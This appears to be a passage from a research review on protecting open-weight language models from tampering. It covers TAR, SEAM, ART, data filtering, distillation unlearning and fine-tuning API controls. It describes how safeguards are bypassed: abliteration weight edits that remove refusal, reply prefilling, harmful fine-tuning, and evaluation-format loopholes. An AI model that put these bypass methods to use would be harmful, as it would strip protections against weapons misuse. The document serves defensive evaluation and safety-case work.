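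The safeguard in an early version of the TAR model could be bypassed without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on WMDP biology under the standard procedure, which uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers. A later version corrected this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

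Qi and colleagues also object to counting variations of one attack as separate adversaries. Of the 28 adversaries in the preprint's biology test, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data set with different settings, and the other eight used three other data sets. Qi and colleagues still credit both defences with early progress and accept that such methods may sometimes make attacks harder.

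### Defended models on a common test

Each defence had its own test, which made them hard to compare. *TamperBench*, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues that searches many settings for each attack, runs a common test on five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, all released by the defences' developers. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless content differently, reached a worst-case harm score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR reduced the worst case to about 0.76. But before any attack, TAR scored 18% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

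The team also applied seven defences of its own choosing to each of three models. Four of the defences changed the average harm score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. One of the four was SDD, which, like SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning produce a poor model. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

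These defences might do better with tuned settings and against weaker attacks, closer to those their designers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues tested this for two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, by tuning each against an attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. Booster then cut the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama. Against the full-strength attack, every version still had a harm score of at least 0.82. These defences may therefore help where most of the training data is harmless, but an attacker who chooses all the data can overcome them. The benchmark covers only refusals, so it doesn't test TAR's more successful use, protecting unlearning.

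*TamperTest*, by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), does cover unlearned knowledge, and measures a model throughout an attack instead of only at the end. At each step t, it multiplies safety (the error rate on WMDP biology) by capability (average accuracy on three general tests), then combines the products over the whole attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

The integral scores a safeguard that fails after 400 steps higher than one that fails after 50, whereas a test at step 500 would rank them equally. Multiplying prevents a model from getting a high score by becoming useless. TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text), while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316.

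TAR's safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Guessing among four options would give a safety score of about 0.75, so TAR got fewer hazardous questions right than guessing would, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. This would fit the format problems that Hossain and colleagues saw and the poor conversation score that Che and colleagues gave TAR. It might also explain why the original paper reported a much smaller loss of ability, if its exams credited the most probable letter even when the model couldn't write a proper answer.

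### Attacks that involve no training

TAR and SEAM are designed to withstand fine-tuning, and they assume that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. But a model usually has the relevant knowledge already, and an attacker may only need to stop it refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two methods that require no training: abliteration, the direct weight edit that removes a model's refusal direction, and supplying the first words of a reply. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with each defence to protect its refusals, then measured how many requests it answered from three public sets of harmful requests. The table shows the results before and after abliteration, the more effective method.

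| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The edit did not trigger SEAM's self-destruction, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM penalises movement along the gradient of harmful training, and a direct edit doesn't follow that gradient. TAR held up better, but its MMLU score was only 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Another table in the paper gives TAR's HarmBench rate after editing as 77%, not 33%, so its advantage on that benchmark is uncertain.

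These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single version in advance using other requests, SEAM's rates were 58%, 84% and 8%. With ten versions, the rates were at least 70% on all three sets, so the attack doesn't depend on an exhaustive search.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three open-weight models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, including a Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard. Changing the prompt and the start of the reply, or removing refusal from the model's internal activity, substantially increased the rate of harmful responses. The paper recommends testing open-weight models against changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before release. Testing only fine-tuning misses some of the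 attacks that take the least effort.

### Abliteration-Resistant Tuning

In the same paper, Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). It resembles TAR, but its inner loop simulates weight editing instead of fine-tuning. At each training step, ART finds the simulated edit that makes harmful answers most likely, then changes the original weights so that the edited model becomes worse at giving those answers.

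On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, ART reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered after weight editing from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the share from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%. When the attacker also supplied the start of the reply, the three versions with ART answered between 56% and 68% of harmful requests. Russinovich (August 2026) summarises these results as an escape rate of 0.49 to 0.68. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

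In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, resistance to one kind of attack didn't carry over to another. The figures are the shares of BeaverTails requests that the model answered.

| Safeguard | After harmful fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, and TAR gave limited protection against editing. Combining them kept some of each defence's protection, but the model still answered 43% of requests after one attack and 67% after the other. TAR's rate under weight editing was 83%, compared with 26% in the paper's first experiment with the same model and requests, so a difference in set-up can matter more than the choice of defence. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open-weight models will have to remove harmful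 knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

Research on defences against weight editing is at an early stage. According to *INSEP* (2026), every previous defence had been tested against at most one weight-editing attack, on at most five base models. *INSEP* proposes making harmful and harmless requests harder to distinguish along the direction that the edit removes, and compares seven defences against five attacks on eight models. This test is broader, but it doesn't cover attacks beyond those five.

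### What surviving a list of attacks establishes

Let C(K) be the lowest cost at which any attack in a collection K succeeds. If T contains the attacks that evaluators tried and A contains every possible attack, then

C(A) ≤ C(T)

because adding attacks to a collection can lower the minimum but never raise it. If every attack in T fails on a budget of b, evaluators have shown that C(T) is greater than b. They have not established any minimum for C(A), the figure that matters once anyone can download the weights. A single success at cost b, however, does show that C(A) is no more than b.

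Failed attacks can still be evidence about untested ones, especially if the failed attacks are varied. In I. J. Good's terms, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a sound defence is than a flawed one to survive the tests. A defence that stops one kind of fine-tuning but not weight editing would survive 20 variations of that fine-tuning about as often as a sound defence would, so those 20 results would be weak evidence that the defence is sound. Strong claims have so far held up poorly under independent testing. A 2025 review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

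Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as safe manufacturers do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It says nothing about explosives, or about an expert with a whole weekend. A tested defence could support a similar claim in a safety case, setting a minimum cost for a named attacker. With invented figures, it might read:

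> Someone with the weights, $1,000 of compute and no hazardous data of their own cannot make the model correctly answer more than 10% of a stated set of dangerous requests while keeping 90% of its general ability, even with 200 attempts at fine-tuning, weight editing or prompting.

Each condition in this claim addresses a gap in the published tests. TAR and SEAM had weaknesses that appeared only when others tried different methods. A limit on attempts is informative only if evaluators used all the attempts and reported the worst result. The condition about data distinguishes an attacker who recovers knowledge from the model from one who supplies it in the training data. The claim also has to specify the model version and level of ability that any loss is measured from, because otherwise a defence could pass by damaging the model before release.

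In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once they have. After refusals were removed, between 51% and 90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw in seven of the eight models he tested, according to a language-model judge. His main claim covers only attackers without an independent source of correct information, and he states that releasing the original, undefended model would void the protection. He also found that an attacker who compared 64 answers to each request could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. He doesn't consider the method ready for deployment, partly because it can't yet guarantee that the false answers are safe.

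A safeguard may protect less than it seems to, even when there is good evidence for the minimum effort needed to remove it, because only one person has to make that effort. Suppose a defence raised the time needed to remove refusals from 2 days to 20. In the earlier worked example, this would cut the number of people who persist from 94% to 51% of the number with no safeguards. But once somebody publishes an altered copy, nobody else faces the delay. The safety case for an open release should therefore name as its attacker the most capable person likely to remove the safeguards and share the result, even if the main concern is novices.

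## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

TAR, SEAM and ART are all meant to protect a model that has already learned hazardous material. With data filtering, the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training data before training. The developer can then argue in the safety case that the model never learned the material, which is a stronger inability argument than claiming that later training removed it.

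### From "removed" to "never learned"

To show that knowledge is gone from a trained model, a developer has to rule out every trace of it in billions of weights, and fine-tuning has repeatedly exposed such traces. A developer who filtered the data can also point to what went into the model. Training works out the weights θ from the data D and some random choices that have nothing to do with the facts. The weights therefore can't contain more information about an answer Y than the data did:

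I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

If D contains no information about Y, the right-hand side is zero, and the model meets the strict standard that Deeb and Roger set for unlearning. Fine-tuning then has no information about Y to uncover, so an attacker has to supply it.

Real filters miss some documents that contain hazardous information. They also leave in documents from which a capable enough reader could work it out. The developer therefore still has to test the model by fine-tuning it.

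### Training models without dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and hostile applications) and some without. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models.

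The filter first checked each training document for keywords, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, with less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

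The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there. Neither version noticeably reduced scores on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

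O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. In a second test of 1,076 questions, models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance. The longest-answer shortcut also affects how to read other WMDP results, since fine-tuning might restore the ability to guess from the options along with real knowledge.

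The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting, both with and without adversarial training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best. They did worse than circuit breaking with adversarial training only when the attack altered the model's internal activity and the test was multiple-choice. The same attack failed when models judged each answer separately, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge of biology.

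Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. We would expect this if those models had little hidden knowledge to recover. The team also tried adding false biology documents to the training data but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

### How much harder filtering makes the attack

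In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a recorded talk, Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, called the work a proof of concept and put the improvement over earlier safeguards at "a factor of like 10x". The paper claims more than an order of magnitude. Both figures compare the length of attack that models withstood, which was 10,000 steps for the paper's models and several hundred at most for models with safeguards added after training. The claim is fair for this experiment, but other experiments give very different ratios.

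In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either whole documents or individual tokens within documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. In their summary, they also report a tenfold advantage over RMU. In the detailed results for the largest model, the fine-tuning attack took 13 times as long as it did against RMU when tokens were deleted, but only 1.5 times as long when whole documents were deleted, as O'Brien and colleagues had done.

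In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied the same measure to medicine and found that filtering alone gave very little protection. They also tried suppressing the subject during training by regularly interrupting ordinary training for a step of gradient ascent on some of the filtered-out documents. The table shows how much medical text each model of about 1 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered one.

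| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 20× |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on about 3,000 times as much text. The subjects and model sizes differ, but the definition of recovery probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, but answering exam questions requires particular facts. Developers who report that a filtered model resists fine-tuning should therefore say what they would have counted as recovery.

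Suppression during training looks promising, and its advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model originally trained on, and every model in the study eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. After a longer attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as the token-filtered one.

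These 2026 studies used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, so they can only suggest what happens at larger scale. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The gap from token filtering widened as models grew, which is encouraging, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training.

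### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Filtering requires the developer to sort the whole training set before training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied a way to get similar protection after training. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

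In their first experiment, they trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three gave nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the difference came from the starting weights.

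In practice, a developer has no perfectly ignorant model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary methods to make a model unlearn the subject, then distilled that model, the teacher, into a student with random initial weights. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data, but the result depended on the teacher. In an arithmetic test where the aim was to forget multiplication and division, RMU produced a poor teacher that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning. The teacher matters because its outputs are part of the student's training data, so by the inequality above, any hazardous information they still carry can pass to the student.

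Starting again from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α gives more resistance, but repairing the damage takes more training. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computing power, and the developer needed to label only 0.01% of the data.

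Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. In a test on WMDP with a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the method consistently slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on the equivalent of 0.015% of the original data. For a large model, 60% of the cost of retraining would still be very expensive, so the method suits developers who plan to distil a model anyway.

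### Why halving the biology data showed little

One result in OpenAI's study of *gpt-oss* seems to be evidence against filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related data sets for *gpt-oss*, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores in general science and mathematics. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, found that the two did about equally well on biology, and concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

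The two models in this comparison may differ in other ways, but the main difficulty is that halving the data rarely removes a fact. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the developer deletes each one independently with probability one half, at least one copy will almost certainly remain.

| Chance of deleting each document | Average number of copies left | Chance that no copy is left |
|---|---|---|
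| 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

After the halving, the model still trains on the fact about ten times. The comparison shows that a model can learn biology from fewer repetitions, but it provides little evidence about a model never trained on the material. OpenAI had also filtered the *gpt-oss* training data for hazardous content, but the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

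The table also shows how thorough filtering has to be, because a filter that catches 90% of relevant documents still leaves most such facts in the data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. The models kept their useful abilities, and their above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third. On a four-option test, that would be equivalent to a fall from 55% to 45%, so filtering reduced the models' hazardous knowledge but left much of it in place.

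### Knowledge that reaches the model anyway

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

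O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a paper with a search tool could read it without the model, so the uplift may be small. This argument is reasonable for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing for a long technical paper that a novice could find but not understand.

Larger models may also learn more from what a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Filtering worked better on larger models in their experiments, but they warn that it might start to fail in models able to learn a dangerous subject from a few stray samples. They also found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more data, but this somewhat weakens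 the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

One alternative to filtering is to confine what the model learns about a hazardous subject to a separate set of weights, which the developer then deletes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did. Filtering also requires a separate training run for each combination of permitted subjects, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) avoids with a related approach. With these methods, a developer could offer a restricted model to the public and a full one to vetted users. An open release would have to leave out the weights that hold the restricted knowledge.

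A well-resourced actor can teach the model the knowledge that was left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the bottleneck to be good training data, which might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to obtain. That requirement would stop many novices, but not a state laboratory or a novice who could download a retrained copy.

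### Skills that grow out of general ability

Filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works poorly on general tendencies such as toxicity, because models trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier detects text about a subject, which isn't always the text that gives a model its abilities in that subject.

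To keep a model from learning to hack, for example, a developer could delete hacking manuals and published attack code, but finding a security hole also requires reading a program closely and noticing where it goes wrong. A model learns that skill from ordinary programming and debugging, so a filter thorough enough to remove it would also ruin the model as a coding assistant. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by a company that releases open-weight models, raises the possibility of data curation only for dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. Even for those, it calls curation an active research question rather than an established solution.

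## What a provider of a fine-tuning API can still claim

If filtering can't remove a dangerous skill from a model, a company that sells fine-tuning of that model has to make a safeguard argument about its customers' versions. It has to show that each version it serves adds an acceptably small risk, and that it will find and withdraw any exception before it causes serious harm.

Stanford HAI concludes that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The risks still differ because an API provider runs every version of its model on its own computers and can intervene at several points.

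| Control | Claim it supports | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Few customers intend misuse, and a banned one can't easily return | The time and money testers need to open an account under a false identity |
| Screening of training data | Data meant to produce a harmful model rarely reaches training | How many known harmful data sets it stops, and how many honest ones |
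| Safety tests of the trained model | The customer's version keeps the safeguards that evaluators measured | How many deliberately weakened versions fail, with a red team's longer tests as a check |
| Monitoring of use | The provider notices misuse that got past the earlier controls | How much staged misuse it notices, and how quickly |
| Withdrawal | The provider can correct a dangerous deployment in time | Timed drills that include every copy of the version |

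### From application to withdrawal

In August 2024, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to developers on every paid tier, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). A provider learns little about a customer's intentions from payment, so one that checks nothing else relies mostly on later controls. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks* directs life scientists who need a less restricted model to a special access programme with its own criteria. A provider could set similar criteria for fine-tuning, at least for its most capable models.

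An honest customer may also build a product on its fine-tuned model and open it to thousands of strangers. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that such customers attach a stable identifier to each user's requests. This lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the whole organisation, but the block works only if the customer stops that person from opening another account.

Next, the customer uploads training data. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, screens the data automatically. If the screening finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the kinds of harm found. OpenAI also screens files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes the message they received when OpenAI rejected their file. It said the file contained "too many examples" that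 break the usage policies, or tried to create forbidden outputs. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's check on training files differs from its public tool.

Screening can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its checks rejected training data for a classifier because some examples were violent. The project needed those examples, and the organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its finished models. A provider that verifies a customer's purpose could make an exception for such a project, so better customer checks would also help data screening block less legitimate work.

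Published work, including *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), finds that screening each item separately has limits. A training file that passes such screening is therefore weak evidence about the resulting model, so the safety case needs tests of the model itself.

After training, OpenAI tests the customer's model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many test examples fail. Microsoft also tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it. These tests address the fine-tuning defeater directly because they examine the altered weights rather than the original model.

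OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test requests, so an outsider can't estimate risk from a pass. If a version answers none of 300 relevant harmful requests, the provider can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of requests of that kind. With 30 requests, the limit is about 10%. The requests also have to match the harm in the safety case. None of the 13 categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons, although help with such weapons would presumably count as instructions for illegal acts. A provider worried about them would need to add requests written by experts.

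The result should also be repeatable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied in the discussion that OpenAI had fixed the problem, so this may have been a temporary fault. A provider that relies on such tests should still measure how often repeated runs disagree.

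Monitoring begins once a fine-tuned model is in use. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it said it monitored usage and continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models. Its documentation describes a more detailed process for GPT-5 and later models. Classifiers rate the risk of each request, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and an email warning. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. But OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples, so the GPT-5 process isn't evidence of how closely OpenAI monitors its customers' fine-tuned models.

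A warning that took a week to arrive would fit within the one-month correction period in the earlier safety case, but it would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in days. A customer's fine-tuning doesn't change the provider's filters and monitors, but the provider should still test them on fine-tuned models, whose answers may look different from the main model's.

Withdrawal should be the easiest control to demonstrate, since the provider can stop running a model at any time, but the provider needs good records. OpenAI saves intermediate versions from the last three passes through the training data. Customers can use these versions, and can also start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. A provider that withdraws a dangerous version therefore has to find its intermediate copies and any later models built on it, and should also include them in its safety tests.

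### Judging the data set, the model and the account

The provider can make up for some of the weaknesses of item-by-item screening by reviewing the fine-tuning job as a whole. It can check what a model would learn from the entire file and whether that fits the customer's stated purpose. It can also give the original and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests and compare their answers. If the fine-tuned model refuses far fewer of them, that is a reason to block it, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the data.

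The account's history matters because a hostile customer can try more than once. Suppose the tests miss 5% of harmful versions and each attempt is independent. A customer who submits 20 harmful jobs has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider suspends the account after three jobs fail the tests, the chance falls to 14%. Opening a new account restarts the count, so this protection depends on the customer checks.

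Combining evidence also helps a provider avoid punishing honest customers. Suppose one job in 1,000 is hostile, and a check flags 95% of hostile jobs and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it flags 95 hostile jobs and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged jobs are hostile. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags a job, the chance that it is hostile rises to about 27%, which would justify a human review but hardly an automatic ban.

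Two checks may share the same blind spots, which would make both calculations too optimistic. A red team could test for this by submitting complete jobs through the service, with the same access as a customer, and recording which ones get past every control. A provider that reports only how well each control works separately hasn't shown how well they work together.

### Repairing the model after the customer's training

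A provider that holds the weights can also modify the customer's fine-tuned model before serving it. It can repeat refusal training or unlearning, or mix safety examples into the customer's data during training, an approach listed in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*. Repeating full safety training for every customer would be expensive, so a repair that the provider can prepare once and reuse would be valuable.

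McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, present such a method, called K-FADE. Like gradient ascent, it moves the weights so that text in the forget set becomes less likely, but it corrects the direction of each step:

θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇L(θ)

L is the model's error on the forget set, and the matrix G measures how sensitive its answers on the retain set are to changes in the weights. For a small change δ, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new answers is about

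½ δᵀGδ

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of G shortens the step in directions that would disturb ordinary answers a lot and lengthens it in directions that would hardly change them. In a toy model with two weights, suppose that moving either weight suppresses hazardous text equally well, but moving the first disturbs ordinary answers 100 times as much. Gradient ascent moves both weights by the same amount, while the corrected step moves the second 100 times as far as the first and suppresses about five times as much hazardous text for the same total disturbance.

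In a real model, G has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. K-FADE approximates the part of G for each weight matrix using two much smaller matrices. McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on Zephyr-7B, which several earlier unlearning experiments also used.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU | Change in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
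| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

(The last column gives the average divergence per token from the original model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.)

K-FADE suppressed hazardous answers about as well as the other two methods and caused a little over half as much disturbance as RMU. Small side effects matter especially for a fine-tuning service because the provider would apply the same change to every customer's version.

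None of the methods withstood fine-tuning. After 200 training steps, the models had regained nearly all of their lost biology score. General encyclopaedia text restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores, although irrelevant examples had failed to restore RMU-type models in *Beyond Forgetting*. K-FADE resisted the encyclopaedia text best but failed against harmless biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that it isn't an effective defence for a model whose weights an attacker has.

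The provider of an API can instead let the customer's training finish and then add the stored change:

θ_served = θ_tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_base)

For example, if unlearning lowered one of the base model's weights from 2.0 to 1.7, the stored change is −0.3. If a customer's training moved the same weight to 2.4, the provider adds the stored change and serves the model with a weight of 2.1. The repair uses almost no compute because it takes one addition per weight and no further training.

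Adding the stored K-FADE change lowered the biology score again, even for versions trained on part of the forget set. It restored more of the unlearning than the stored changes from RMU and ELM did, but not all of it. A fixed change can't be ideal for every customer, because fine-tuning may alter its effect, so the provider has to test each repaired version. It also has to check that the model still performs the customer's own task, since the reapplication experiment scored biology questions. The experiment didn't test adding the change a second time, which the provider might need to do if a customer starts another job from a repaired version.

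This evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. McKinney and colleagues expect the method to scale, and their timings on models of up to 14 billion parameters show that the time needed to approximate G grows roughly in proportion to model size. Those timings don't show whether the stored change would still work on a larger model after a customer trains it.

In an online discussion of attacks on RMU, one of its authors made a related argument. The author wrote that the original work was mostly meant for fine-tuning APIs, where an adversary could fine-tune the base model and the defender could then apply unlearning before serving it. On this view, an attack that fine-tunes the model after unlearning doesn't test RMU in its intended setting. The point is fair, but it helps only a provider that repeats the unlearning after every fine-tuning job. If a provider unlearned the base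 model only once, before any customer fine-tuned it, the attacks do apply.

The same author wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as something closer to robust refusal. The answer determines which argument a provider can base on the repair. If the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights and the repair makes it hard to reach, the provider has a safeguard argument. Its red team then has to try to extract the knowledge from repaired versions by prompting, since that is the customer's only way to get it until the next training job.

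### Ordinary customers who weaken refusals by accident

Honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and catching hostile customers doesn't prevent this. The provider needs a separate claim to cover honest customers, for instance that their fine-tuned models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the original. Screening would find nothing harmful in the purpose of the job or the content of the data, so support for this claim has to come mainly from testing the fine-tuned models and repairing their refusals.

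The natural evidence is a random sample of customers' models, with safety test results from before and after fine-tuning. An average over all customers could hide a serious loss of safety in one line of business, so the provider should also break the results down by type of data and type of harm. Experiments on public data sets are a useful supplement, but those data sets may not resemble what customers upload.

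A pass threshold meant to catch hostile versions may be too lenient to limit the total risk from many customers' versions. Suppose the original model answers 1% of harmful requests, a customer's version answers 3%, and the threshold is 5%. The version passes although it answers three times as many harmful requests as the original. If many versions show the same increase, the total added risk could be considerable even if each one passes. The provider therefore needs a limit on the average increase across versions as well as a limit on the worst version.

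Honest customers can help because they don't want to deploy an unsafe product. OpenAI tells them which categories their fine-tuned model failed, suggests adding training examples to correct it, and advises them to run their own tests. This is sensible advice, but a safety case can rely on customers' tests only if the provider checks that customers run them.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, organisations have been able to create jobs only if they have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

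Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the models they derive from. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, OpenAI has set that date at 14 January 2027, eight days after the last day for new fine-tuning jobs. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer, so the provider's safety case may have to cover a few old versions after that date.

OpenAI has given a commercial reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a company email telling developers that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that OpenAI was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted email and OpenAI's published notices don't mention safety as a motive, so the closure isn't evidence that the company's controls had failed. It does simplify OpenAI's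 future safety cases, because customers who can only send prompts can't change the weights.

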